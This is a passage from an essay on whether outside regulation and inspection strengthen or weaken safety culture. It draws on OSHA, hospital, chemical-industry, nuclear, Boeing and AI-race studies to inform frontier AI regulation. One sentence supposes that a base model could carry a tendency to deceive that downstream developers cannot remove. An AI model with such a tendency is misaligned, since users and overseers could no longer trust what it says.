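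*Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of a paper by Johnson, reports that a press release about a fine from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) led to 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within about five kilometres. A typical inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace. Publicity about a nearby employer's fine therefore seems to improve compliance more than an inspection does. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The effect reached employers up to 50 kilometres away, and injuries also fell.

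Most of the measured benefit of public shaming came from firms that OSHA had not criticised, which had less reason to feel insulted and so were less likely to react with a backlash. These firms don't seem to have acted from conscience, since there was no improvement in areas with weak unions. Johnson thinks employers feared how their workers would respond to bad publicity.

The finding goes further than earlier evidence on deterrence. ISHN's *Study* (2015), a safety trade magazine article, describes a research review that found strong evidence that actual penalties reduce injuries, but only limited to mixed evidence that the threat of inspection does. Perhaps a threat works only when employers hear about it.

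### Whether the effect lasts

If an inspection improves safety culture, the benefit should last after the inspector leaves. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena studied this in American hospitals in 2017. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months to watch how staff wash their hands, manage drugs and keep notes. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation.

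A study of Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals compared those admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it. About 7.0% of the patients admitted during inspections died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% of the others. At major teaching hospitals, patients admitted during inspections were almost 6% less likely to die within 30 days than the others.

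According to *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's article about the study for Harvard Medical School, the benefit disappeared soon after the inspectors left. It also had no clear connection to what the inspectors checked, since hospital-acquired infections did not fall. The researchers suspect that staff paid more attention because they were being watched. Jena had thought it quite possible that the disruption from inspections would harm patients.

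These hospital results are almost the reverse of what Arnold feared, because a stressful inspection improved care for a week. But staff did not internalise whatever they did differently. The benefit in California may have lasted longer because many workplace hazards need only one repair, such as fitting a guard to a machine. Doctors have to pay attention to each new patient, and much of the safety work at an AI company, such as noticing an odd test result, is more like this.

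Accreditation as a whole may have a more lasting effect. The review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* identified 24 studies of how accreditation affects patients. Fifteen found benefits, five found none, and no study found overall harm. Most of the evidence on mortality came from two accreditation schemes. Hospitals that comply well may also be better run in other ways.

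*The effect of the Labour Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on compliance* reports a Norwegian experiment that measured compliance rather than health. Researchers assigned municipal home-care services to receive an inspection, guidance workshops or neither. Two years or more later, the inspected services complied better than the control group, while the workshops had no significant effect. Explaining the rules apparently wasn't enough on its own, although the experiment didn't test whether an explanation makes an inspection work better.

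### How large a fine has to be

Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, examined how fines affect the business itself by comparing fined plants with similar unfined ones. All were American plants that had their first surprise OSHA inspection between 2000 and 2015.

His model of a plant's decision is simple. Fixing a hazard costs *C* per worker and saves the plant *δ* per worker, for instance through fewer injury claims. If the plant does nothing, an inspector comes with probability *π*, makes it fix the hazard anyway and adds a fine of *F* per worker. The plant complies in advance if

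δ − C ≥ π(δ − C − F)

Suppose that fixing a hazard has a net cost (C − δ) of $100 per worker and the chance of an inspection is 2%. A plant that complies loses $100 for certain. A plant that waits has a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing $100 plus the fine. The two choices cost the same on average when

0.02 × (100 + F) = 100

This gives F = $4,900 per worker. In general, the fine must be at least (C − δ)(1 − π)/π. Watson's printed formula for the optimal fine appears to have the fraction upside down. It gives a fine of about $2.04, which would make ignoring the rule cost the plant only about $2 per worker on average, so the plant would not comply.

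The necessary fine falls quickly as inspections become more likely:

| Chance of inspection | Fine per worker needed to justify a $100 net cost |
|---|---|
| 1% | $9,900 |
| 2% | $4,900 |
| 10% | $900 |
| 50% | $100 |

OSHA inspects less than 1% of workplaces in a year, and its average fine is about $100 per worker. Even with a 2% chance of inspection, avoiding a fine of that size would justify a net cost of only about $2 per worker. Many employers take more expensive precautions than that, so they must overestimate the risk of a fine or have other reasons to comply, such as their reputation or concern for their staff. This makes Arnold's worry more serious, because a regulator with such weak threats depends heavily on goodwill. But it also means widespread backlash should be easy to see in the injury figures, and injuries fell on average.

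Frontier AI developers are few enough that a regulator could inspect every one, and a moderate fine would then be a much stronger deterrent.

Watson found that the effect on a plant depended on the size of its fine. At plants fined less than $100 per worker, employment rose by nearly 5% at its peak, but the gain faded over a few years. Their yearly chance of closing dropped by about half a percentage point, from a normal rate of about 1%. At plants with higher fines, employment fell at first and the chance of closing rose by about 70%, which would mean about 17 closures a year per 1,000 plants instead of 10.

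These estimates are uncertain. Averaged over the years after the inspection, the two changes in employment and the rise in closures among heavily fined plants (p = 0.16) were not statistically significant. The fall in closures among lightly fined plants was borderline (p = 0.07). OSHA also sets higher fines for graver dangers, so heavily fined plants may have been worse run and more likely to fail anyway.

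Watson's explanation is that managers sometimes overlook precautions that would save them money. Protecting construction workers from lead may require little more than washing their clothes, and it prevents illnesses that are expensive for the employer. The average fine for a lead violation is $12 per worker. Protecting workers from methylene chloride, another chemical used in construction, requires air filtration systems that cost thousands of dollars, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker. Enforcing the lead rule may therefore save the employer money, while enforcing the methylene chloride rule protects workers at the employer's expense.

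None of this evidence measures attitudes to safety, but it is relevant to the debate about resentment. Managers can be wrong about which rules are pointless, and some rules that look like red tape may pay for themselves. The evidence also shows that heavy enforcement can hurt a firm without any backlash, because the precautions are expensive. Watson adds that very high fines can discourage even safe activity when it isn't clear what compliance requires. Rules for frontier AI are often unclear in this way.

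### The case for backlash

Averages can hide inspections that provoke a backlash, and the best arguments that this happens concern how inspectors behave. In *Going by the Book*, Bardach and Kagan drew on extensive interviews with officials and businesses to argue that American regulation often produced requirements that were sensible in general but unreasonable in a particular workplace. An inspector who goes by the book has to cite every violation, including harmless ones. Managers who think a citation is absurd may contest it, do the minimum and stop telling the inspector about problems she hasn't noticed. Bardach and Kagan favoured inspectors who use their judgement and overlook trivial violations in return for real improvements.

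In *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993), the criminologist Lawrence Sherman gave a more general account of how punishment can backfire. He noted that punishment sometimes reduces later crime, sometimes increases it and sometimes has no effect. He theorized that people who accept a punishment as fair can acknowledge their shame, which helps to deter them, while people who think it unfair may refuse to feel ashamed and take pride in defying the authority. According to *Defiance Theory & Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, social ties also help determine whether someone experiences a punishment as a stigma and reacts with rage.

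Defiance theory explains resistance more by unfair treatment than by the loss of a freedom, which is the focus of Brehm's reactance theory. A researcher who accepts that a law is necessary could still become defiant if an investigator treats her like a criminal over a late form.

The most relevant test comes from Australian nursing homes, where Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite interviewed inspectors about their attitudes and then looked at how well the homes complied at the next inspection. According to the summary in *Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice* (Harris, 2006), homes complied best when inspectors made their disapproval clear but treated staff with respect, less well when inspectors were permissive, and worst when inspectors disapproved without respect. In another analysis of Australian homes, compliance improved more when managers felt that inspectors had treated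 them as trustworthy.

Hostile enforcement got worse results than respectful enforcement in these studies, which supports part of the backlash argument. But permissive inspectors also did worse, so the studies don't support leaving people alone. The researchers did not assign inspectors at random, and an inspector may be more respectful towards a home that is already trying to improve. Harris also reports mixed results when researchers tested the underlying theory on other kinds of misconduct.

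The chance of being caught may affect compliance more than the punishment does. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed 410 chief executives of small nursing-home organisations. Those who thought the authorities were likely to detect violations tended to comply somewhat better. The researchers found no such link with how likely or severe the executives expected punishment to be. But the available sanctions varied little, so the study could not show what much harsher ones would do.

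### Graduated enforcement

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to get the benefits of both cooperation and punishment in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator should start gently and become tougher only if the firm doesn't respond. They drew this as a pyramid, because most cases should end near the bottom:

1. The inspector explains the problem and tries to persuade the firm to fix it.
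2. If the firm does nothing, the regulator sends a formal warning.
3. If that fails, it imposes a civil penalty.
4. It can then bring a criminal prosecution.
5. As a last resort, it suspends or revokes the firm's licence.

*Minimally Sufficient Deterrence* (Braithwaite, 2018) argues that a regulator should normally begin with a conversation, even when the matter is serious, and skip to tougher measures only for a compelling reason. When the firm reforms, the regulator should return to milder ones. It can also reward firms that go beyond the rules, for example with prizes or research grants for better compliance systems. Severe penalties should be rare, but the threat of them should be believable so that firms take the conversation seriously.

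Warning firms before fining them addresses most of Bardach, Kagan and Sherman's worries. A firm that made an honest mistake can correct it, and one that thinks a rule is absurd can say so before the regulator fines it. If the regulator does punish a firm after several warnings, the firm's staff will find it harder to call the punishment unfair.

Braithwaite writes that punishment provokes more defiance than deterrence in most circumstances. He is writing mainly about crime, though, and the studies of workplace inspections suggest that deterrence outweighs defiance there. Perhaps this is because OSHA's visits are more like the milder steps at the bottom of his enforcement pyramid than like prison.

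Graduated enforcement has problems too. In Pennsylvania, only inspections with penalties reduced injuries, and in Norway guidance alone had no significant effect, so some firms may ignore the gentle steps. The approach also requires regular contact between regulator and firm. An agency that inspects a random 1% of workplaces a year visits each one about once a century, which is too rarely to escalate. This would be less of a problem for AI if the regulator had only a few frontier developers to inspect. A more serious problem for AI is that a warning comes too late if the first violation causes a catastrophe. Braithwaite's exception for compelling reasons would cover such cases, but the regulator would have to recognise them in time.

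### What injury counts leave out

The inspection studies measure total safety (*S* in the earlier sum), not voluntary effort (*c*). A 9.4% drop in injuries could mean that staff became more careful, or that new machine guards more than made up for staff becoming less careful. Injuries that OSHA's standards don't cover also fell, which supports the first explanation but doesn't prove it.

Workers also have a strong reason not to let resentment make them careless, because they are the ones who get hurt. An AI researcher who skips a test is unlikely to suffer for it, and most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. Resentment could therefore damage safety more at an AI company than in a factory. The California firms were also small, with an average of 34 employees, and the Pennsylvania study found no benefit at workplaces with more than 250. The leading AI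 companies are much larger than that.

Rare disasters are even harder to study. Suppose each of the 409 inspected California firms had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major explosion every year. Over five years, we would expect about two explosions, or about four if backlash doubled the risk. But even if the risk had not changed, four or more would happen by chance about one time in seven. Counting explosions at these firms would therefore be a poor way to find out whether inspections had raised the risk.

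Ordinary injury rates are also a poor guide to the risk of disasters, because different precautions prevent each. An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel later concluded that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents at its American refineries.

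## Industry self-regulation with and without a regulator behind it

Injury counts are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, so this section looks at industries that tried to prevent disasters by policing themselves. American chemical companies did this largely without outside checks, while nuclear operators did it under a powerful regulator. Self-policing should work better with a regulator behind it if regulation complements companies' own efforts, but should work best where regulators stay away if regulation substitutes for those efforts. The evidence mostly supports the view that they are complements, though the industries differ in many other ways.

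### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at a careless company could also hurt careful ones. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people think lack self-control, can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe.

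The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required a company to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but let it decide how much waste to cut. This was much like management-based regulation, except that no regulator checked the plans. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

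King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme with data from 3,606 American chemical plants. They compared the toxic emissions each plant had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996 with those of plants of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their competitors were more likely to be members. Relative to their competitors, members then improved more slowly than non-members did.

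When King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox found no sign in either test that the programme helped.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. The cuts sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards these companies. They think some members joined for protection, because membership made companies look alike to outsiders and a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

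Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found a worse result. To separate the programme's effect from differences in the kinds of companies that joined, they looked for factors that made a company likely to join but didn't directly affect the plant being studied. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more willing to join, but it wouldn't directly cause Dow to clean up a plant in Louisiana.

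They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. If King and Lenox are right about the motive, voluntary effort fell because outside pressure had weakened, whereas Arnold feared that stronger pressure would reduce it.

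### Accidents and outside audits

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that Responsible Care did better on safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that membership cut the yearly number of these accidents from 4.3 to 1.3 per 100 plants, or by 69%.

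This estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.6 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.1. The programme looks so effective because the model implies that, without it, members would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members. In a simpler comparison of similar plants, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The main estimate was also not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the programme had no clear effect on fatal accidents.

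Still, there are good reasons why a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. An accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and workers want to avoid getting hurt. Managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention to safety. Cutting pollution often takes expensive new equipment, and companies gained little from doing it because many of the chemicals in the study were not regulated. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation is best treated as a complement to regulation, because the law helps determine which promises companies benefit from keeping.

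King and Lenox hoped that outside verification would fix the programme, and the association made independent certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. A certifier can confirm that a company has a management system without finding out whether it works, a weakness that ship's officers and fish farmers in Norway also described.

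### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it frightened the public and made every American nuclear company look unsafe. Before the end of the year, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants. They watch operators at work, interview staff and grade the plant, usually about every two years. INPO gives the grades to the plant's chief executive and also shares them at an annual meeting with the heads of the other companies, so a chief executive with a bad grade has to face peers whose own businesses depend on his plant. James Ellis, who used to run INPO, puts the engagement of chief executives first among five reasons why INPO works.

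They depend on it partly because of insurance. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, up to a maximum that is now more than $150 million per reactor. Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the federal regulator, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact". He points out that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant without it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The industry's own insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

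*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gave the first in-depth account of how the nuclear power industry changed, and judged its self-regulation a surprising success. But Rees did not think INPO could have succeeded alone. King and Lenox report his view that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can shut them down, served as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and one of these disclosures led to a shutdown.

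The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania illustrates his point. INPO criticised its management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's top executives left in 1988. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant.

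Devanney disagrees. He thinks that insurance gave INPO its power, and that INPO's inspectors were skilled operators while the commission's were "inept, paperwork pushers". Peach Bottom is evidence against this explanation, since the plant's owner had faced the same insurers all along. His explanation also relies on government, because a federal law made the operators liable for one another's accidents.

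Critics on the other side have said that the commission was too weak. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the industry couldn't be trusted to regulate itself, and that the commission lacked the resources or the commitment to do the job. If that was true, the commission may not have needed to be very active, as long as every company believed that it could close a plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) considered the commission's internal culture as bad as that of the troubled plants, yet wrote that its interventions had restored a positive safety culture at several of them. Coming from a critic, this is fairly good evidence against the idea that outsiders can only damage a safety culture.

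The industry's results improved. A typical American reactor delivered about 63% of its potential output in 1980 and about 92% by 2014, and the typical number of emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year to none. But the improvement can't all be attributed to INPO. Every operator joined at about the same time, so there were no non-members for comparison. The commission also tightened its own rules after the accident, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that electricity deregulation later made reactors run more of the time. Ellis himself describes self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

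INPO shares its assessments with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the understanding that the public won't see them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold them from a campaign group. This confidentiality probably makes operators more candid, as it did in aviation, but it also means outsiders have to take much of INPO's success on trust. The two bodies still work closely together and jointly prepared the commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

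Besides the regulator, King and Lenox mention two advantages that INPO had over Responsible Care. It had far fewer members, and they competed less because of economic regulation. INPO had 26 members when Ellis described it, whereas Responsible Care had 160 in 1996. Frontier AI developers are few enough to watch each other closely, as nuclear operators do, but they compete fiercely. No American agency licenses their models, and no law makes them pay for one another's accidents. In those respects, their early voluntary commitments resembled Responsible Care more than INPO.

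### Boeing and delegated oversight

In aviation, the US regulator has given up some of its direct control over design checks. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so for decades it has authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, and they answered to FAA staff. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to Boeing managers.

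Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had left much of the assessment of this software to Boeing. Congressional investigators later obtained a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did such checks. Of those who responded, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

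Congress then ordered an independent review of safety culture at manufacturers with this kind of authority. A panel of 24 experts examined Boeing, reading more than 4,000 pages of documents and interviewing more than 250 people. Its report, which the FAA published in February 2024, contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Many employees could not explain how the company's safety procedures applied to them, and some were unsure which of several reporting systems to use. Boeing had reorganised the unit that worked for the FAA to protect it from interference, but managers could still retaliate against the unit's staff through pay and layoff decisions.

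The findings show that Boeing had documented a safety culture but put little of it into practice, much like the paper compliance in corporate privacy offices. They also count against the simplest version of the substitutes theory, because the FAA had handed Boeing a great deal of responsibility and Boeing did not respond by taking more care.

But the case can't show that delegation weakened Boeing's culture, because the panel had no comparable measurement from before 2009. Other explanations are just as plausible, including the 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, which many former employees blame for putting finance ahead of engineering, and the rush to compete with a new Airbus model. European authorities also let Airbus certify much of its own design work, and Airbus has had no similar crisis. When the panel began work in 2023, Boeing's culture was still weak even though the FAA had been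 watching the company more closely for about four years.

The FAA's arrangement with Boeing also differed from the chemical companies' self-regulation, because the Boeing employees who did the checking applied government rules with government authority. The weakness was that Boeing controlled those employees' careers, and a regulator can correct that without taking back all the checking.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

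Industry comparisons like these can't isolate the effect of a regulator. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, came closer by comparing American industrial plants that were all subject to the Clean Air Act, from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered to reduce penalties for companies that found and reported their own violations, and those that accepted committed to policing their own compliance. Short and Toffel looked at which plants then complied better.

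Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. We would expect this if inspection and internal effort reinforce each other. A manager who takes a promise seriously may find it easier to get money for it when an inspector might visit, and may be less tempted to cut corners when competitors can't get away with it either.

However, plants were less likely to keep a promise made under an explicit threat of punishment. This fits the experiments in which pressure produced effort without acceptance. A simpler explanation is that companies which promise only under threat never intended to keep the promise. Either way, a company's own efforts seem to achieve more when regulators inspect it regularly than when they extract a promise from it.

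Plants with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through on a commitment to police themselves. Toffel and Short found the same pattern in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. Accidental releases of toxic pollution fell at plants that had made this commitment, but the evidence for this came only from plants with clean records. Self-regulation therefore does least for companies with poor records, which most need to improve.

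Regulators also inspected the self-policing plants less. This rewards honest companies and saves money, but it could be risky if regulators' scrutiny helps make companies keep their word. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement. Neither study assigned inspections at random, so closely watched plants may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

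### How a weak standard can lower safety

Regulation can also reduce a company's effort when nobody resents it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a game between two companies. The "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI model. The "specialist" adapts it for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions. The game goes like this:

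1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model and chooses how safe to make it.
4. The specialist can then make it safer.
5. The companies share the revenue, which is higher for a safer product.

Either company can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version of the game, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and the cost of adding safety rises with its square. Suppose they split the revenue equally. Let *g* be the level of safety the generalist reaches and *f* the final level. Their profits are then

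Generalist: f/2 − g²

Specialist: f/2 − (f − g)²

With no regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the safety level, because adding any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final level is 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, just below the 0.5 the product would have reached anyway. The generalist can now add nothing. The specialist's half of the revenue is 0.245 and its costs are 0.49², or about 0.240, so it still makes a tiny profit and carries on. The generalist earns 0.245 without spending anything, more than it earned before. The final level of safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

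In the earlier calculation, the law required the specialist to add 0.24 of effort, and the generalist withdrew 0.25 of voluntary effort. The generalist understood the rule's clear purpose but cut back because someone else now had to do its work. Explaining the rule better or enforcing it more respectfully would therefore make no difference.

The table shows what happens under other rules in the same example, with profits rounded.

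| Rule | Safety the generalist reaches | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

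Only weak rules backfire. In this example, a minimum below 0.375 for the specialist changes nothing, because the generalist still does better by contributing. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by almost a quarter at the bottom of that range. A minimum above 0.5 raises it. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some weak rule of this kind will backfire. When they let the companies bargain over the split, the minimum of 0.49 still backfired. They also found backfiring when they added the model's performance to the game and solved almost 50,000 versions.

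A strong rule on both companies makes the product twice as safe as it would be with no rule, and both companies earn more. They could agree to the same thing without a regulator, but the specialist moves last and could break the agreement. Once the generalist had raised safety to 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.31 by stopping at 0.75 but only 0.25 by continuing to 1.00. If the specialist stopped at 0.75, the generalist would earn only 0.13, less than it gets with no agreement, so it wouldn't take that risk. The rule forces the specialist to reach 1.00, so each company can rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device, and think it may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

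The game is simplified. It assumes that customers pay for safety, that the regulator catches every violation, and that the specialist can supply any safety the generalist leaves out. The last assumption is doubtful for the most serious risks. A company that builds a medical chatbot may be able to stop it giving bad advice, but it probably can't remove a tendency to deceive that the developer left in the underlying model. Laws such as California's SB 53 apply to frontier developers, who are the generalists here, and in the example a rule on the generalist alone raises safety. The backfire is more relevant to proposals to regulate the uses of AI but not the developers of the underlying models.

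### Over-regulation in an AI race

Laufer and colleagues warn against rules that are too weak. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, models the opposite mistake. In the model, teams race to develop a powerful AI technology, and each can follow safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them makes a team faster but risks a disaster in which the team loses everything it has gained. Over time, teams copy the strategies that earn the most.

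Suppose that two careful teams racing each other would each earn an average of 50 a year, and that skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If both skip precautions, they reach prizes faster and would each earn 75, before allowing for disasters. A one-in-three risk of disaster reduces this to 50, so at any higher risk the teams would be better off if both were careful.

But they won't necessarily be careful. A reckless team that races a careful one wins every time and would earn 150 before allowing for disasters, while the careful team earns nothing. If half of a team's opponents are reckless, being careful earns it an average of 25 and being reckless earns it 112.5 before disasters. The risk of disaster has to reach about 78% before being careful pays better. The model therefore has three zones:

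| Risk of disaster from skipping precautions | What teams do | What would be best for the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skip precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Skip precautions | Follow precautions |
| Above 78% | Follow precautions | Follow precautions |

Regulation is most useful in the middle zone. If the regulator punishes every team that skips precautions, including in the lowest zone, it slows work that would have benefited the teams overall. Han and his colleagues call this over-regulation. It is hard to avoid because nobody knows the true level of risk early in a race. As with the weak standard, this result does not depend on anyone resenting the rules.

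In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), the same researchers proposed a compromise in which teams choose whether to make a binding promise to be careful, and either their peers or the government punish those who break it. This did well in all three zones of the model because teams could make the promise only when it was worthwhile. Responsible Care also relied on promises, but it didn't punish members who broke them.

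In these models, whether a rule counts as over-regulation depends on whose losses are included. The reckless team loses its winnings in a disaster but no one else is harmed, so a 30% chance of disaster can be worth taking. If the public would suffer too, a much smaller risk could justify a rule. Teams that endanger other people could also decline to promise anything.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They still write most of the promises themselves, but the state can penalize them for breaking one. When developers are racing each other, a penalty deters them only if it outweighs the advantage of going faster. The law's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

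## Laws that require firms to build a safety culture

A law like SB 53, which requires a company to publish a safety plan and follow it, lets the company decide most of what the plan says. American food processors and chemical plants have worked under similar laws since the 1990s. In 2002 Norway went further and required its oil companies to have a good safety culture. If outside rules usually damaged safety culture, requiring a good one should be especially self-defeating. Norway's requirement seems to have done some good, although the evidence is thin and Norway had advantages that AI regulators mostly lack.

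### How management-based regulation works

A regulator can intervene in how a firm plans its work, in how it does the work or in what results. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, define management-based regulation as intervention at the planning stage. One of their examples is a food safety system that American authorities began to require of fish, meat and poultry processors in the late 1990s. Under this system, a meat plant has to:

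1. List what could contaminate the food at each stage of production.
2. Find the points in the process where it can control each hazard, such as a cooking step.
3. Set a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature.
4. Decide how, and how often, to check the limit.
5. Decide what to do if a check fails, including how to find the cause and keep the affected food off the market.
6. Keep records so that inspectors can see whether it did all this.

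The plant chooses its own limits and methods. Coglianese and Lazer think this suits industries where the government can't easily measure the harm it wants to prevent, and where firms differ too much for one technical rule to fit them all. They also expect managers to find their own rules more reasonable than the government's, and so to comply better. This is close to what Arnold wanted, but it depends on firms writing their own rules, and many Norwegian shipping companies paid consultants to write theirs.

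How much the law has to demand depends on the firm's own interests. Let *K* be the cost of planning and *G* the firm's gain from carrying out the plan, which it learns only once it has planned. A firm plans voluntarily if the gain it expects is greater than *K*, and carries out the plan voluntarily if *G* turns out to be positive. There are four cases:

| Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law has to require |
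|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. They also point out that a law can backfire if it makes firms carry out their plans but doesn't make them plan. Suppose planning costs $60,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save the firm $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm plans. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a hazard that costs $2 million to fix, and the law would force the firm to fix it. The expected gain is then

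0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

so the firm is better off not looking. An AI developer that had to fix every danger its tests revealed would have the same reason to run fewer tests, even if its staff fully supported the law. The law therefore has to require the search as well, and the regulator has to be able to tell a thorough search from a lazy one.

### Whether the plans work

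American food inspectors found it hard to judge the plans. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant, but they could only check whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 of them, nearly always because the plant had not fully analysed its hazards. Another agency inspected fish processors only once a year. About half the time, the production line its inspectors had chosen wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork.

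Food nevertheless became safer. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the share of meat samples containing salmonella fell by about 10–60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from the seven types of bacteria the government tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These figures have no comparison group. The department also introduced limits on salmonella along with the plans, and those limits may explain part of the improvement.

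Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80% of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Toxic emissions in the state fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999, but many other New England states without a comparable law also did better than the national average.

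*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides a better test, using data on just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants to study what happened when 14 states adopted laws of this kind in the 1990s. Toxic releases fell more at plants under these laws than at other plants. The difference was roughly 30%, but it faded about six years after a law took effect. The regulated plants were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution.

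Plants report their own releases to the government, so some of the apparent improvement may come from changes in how they report. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that reported releases can rise or fall depending on whether regulators can verify them. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, which also covers voluntary programmes, estimates that state pollution-prevention programmes cut releases by 11–15%.

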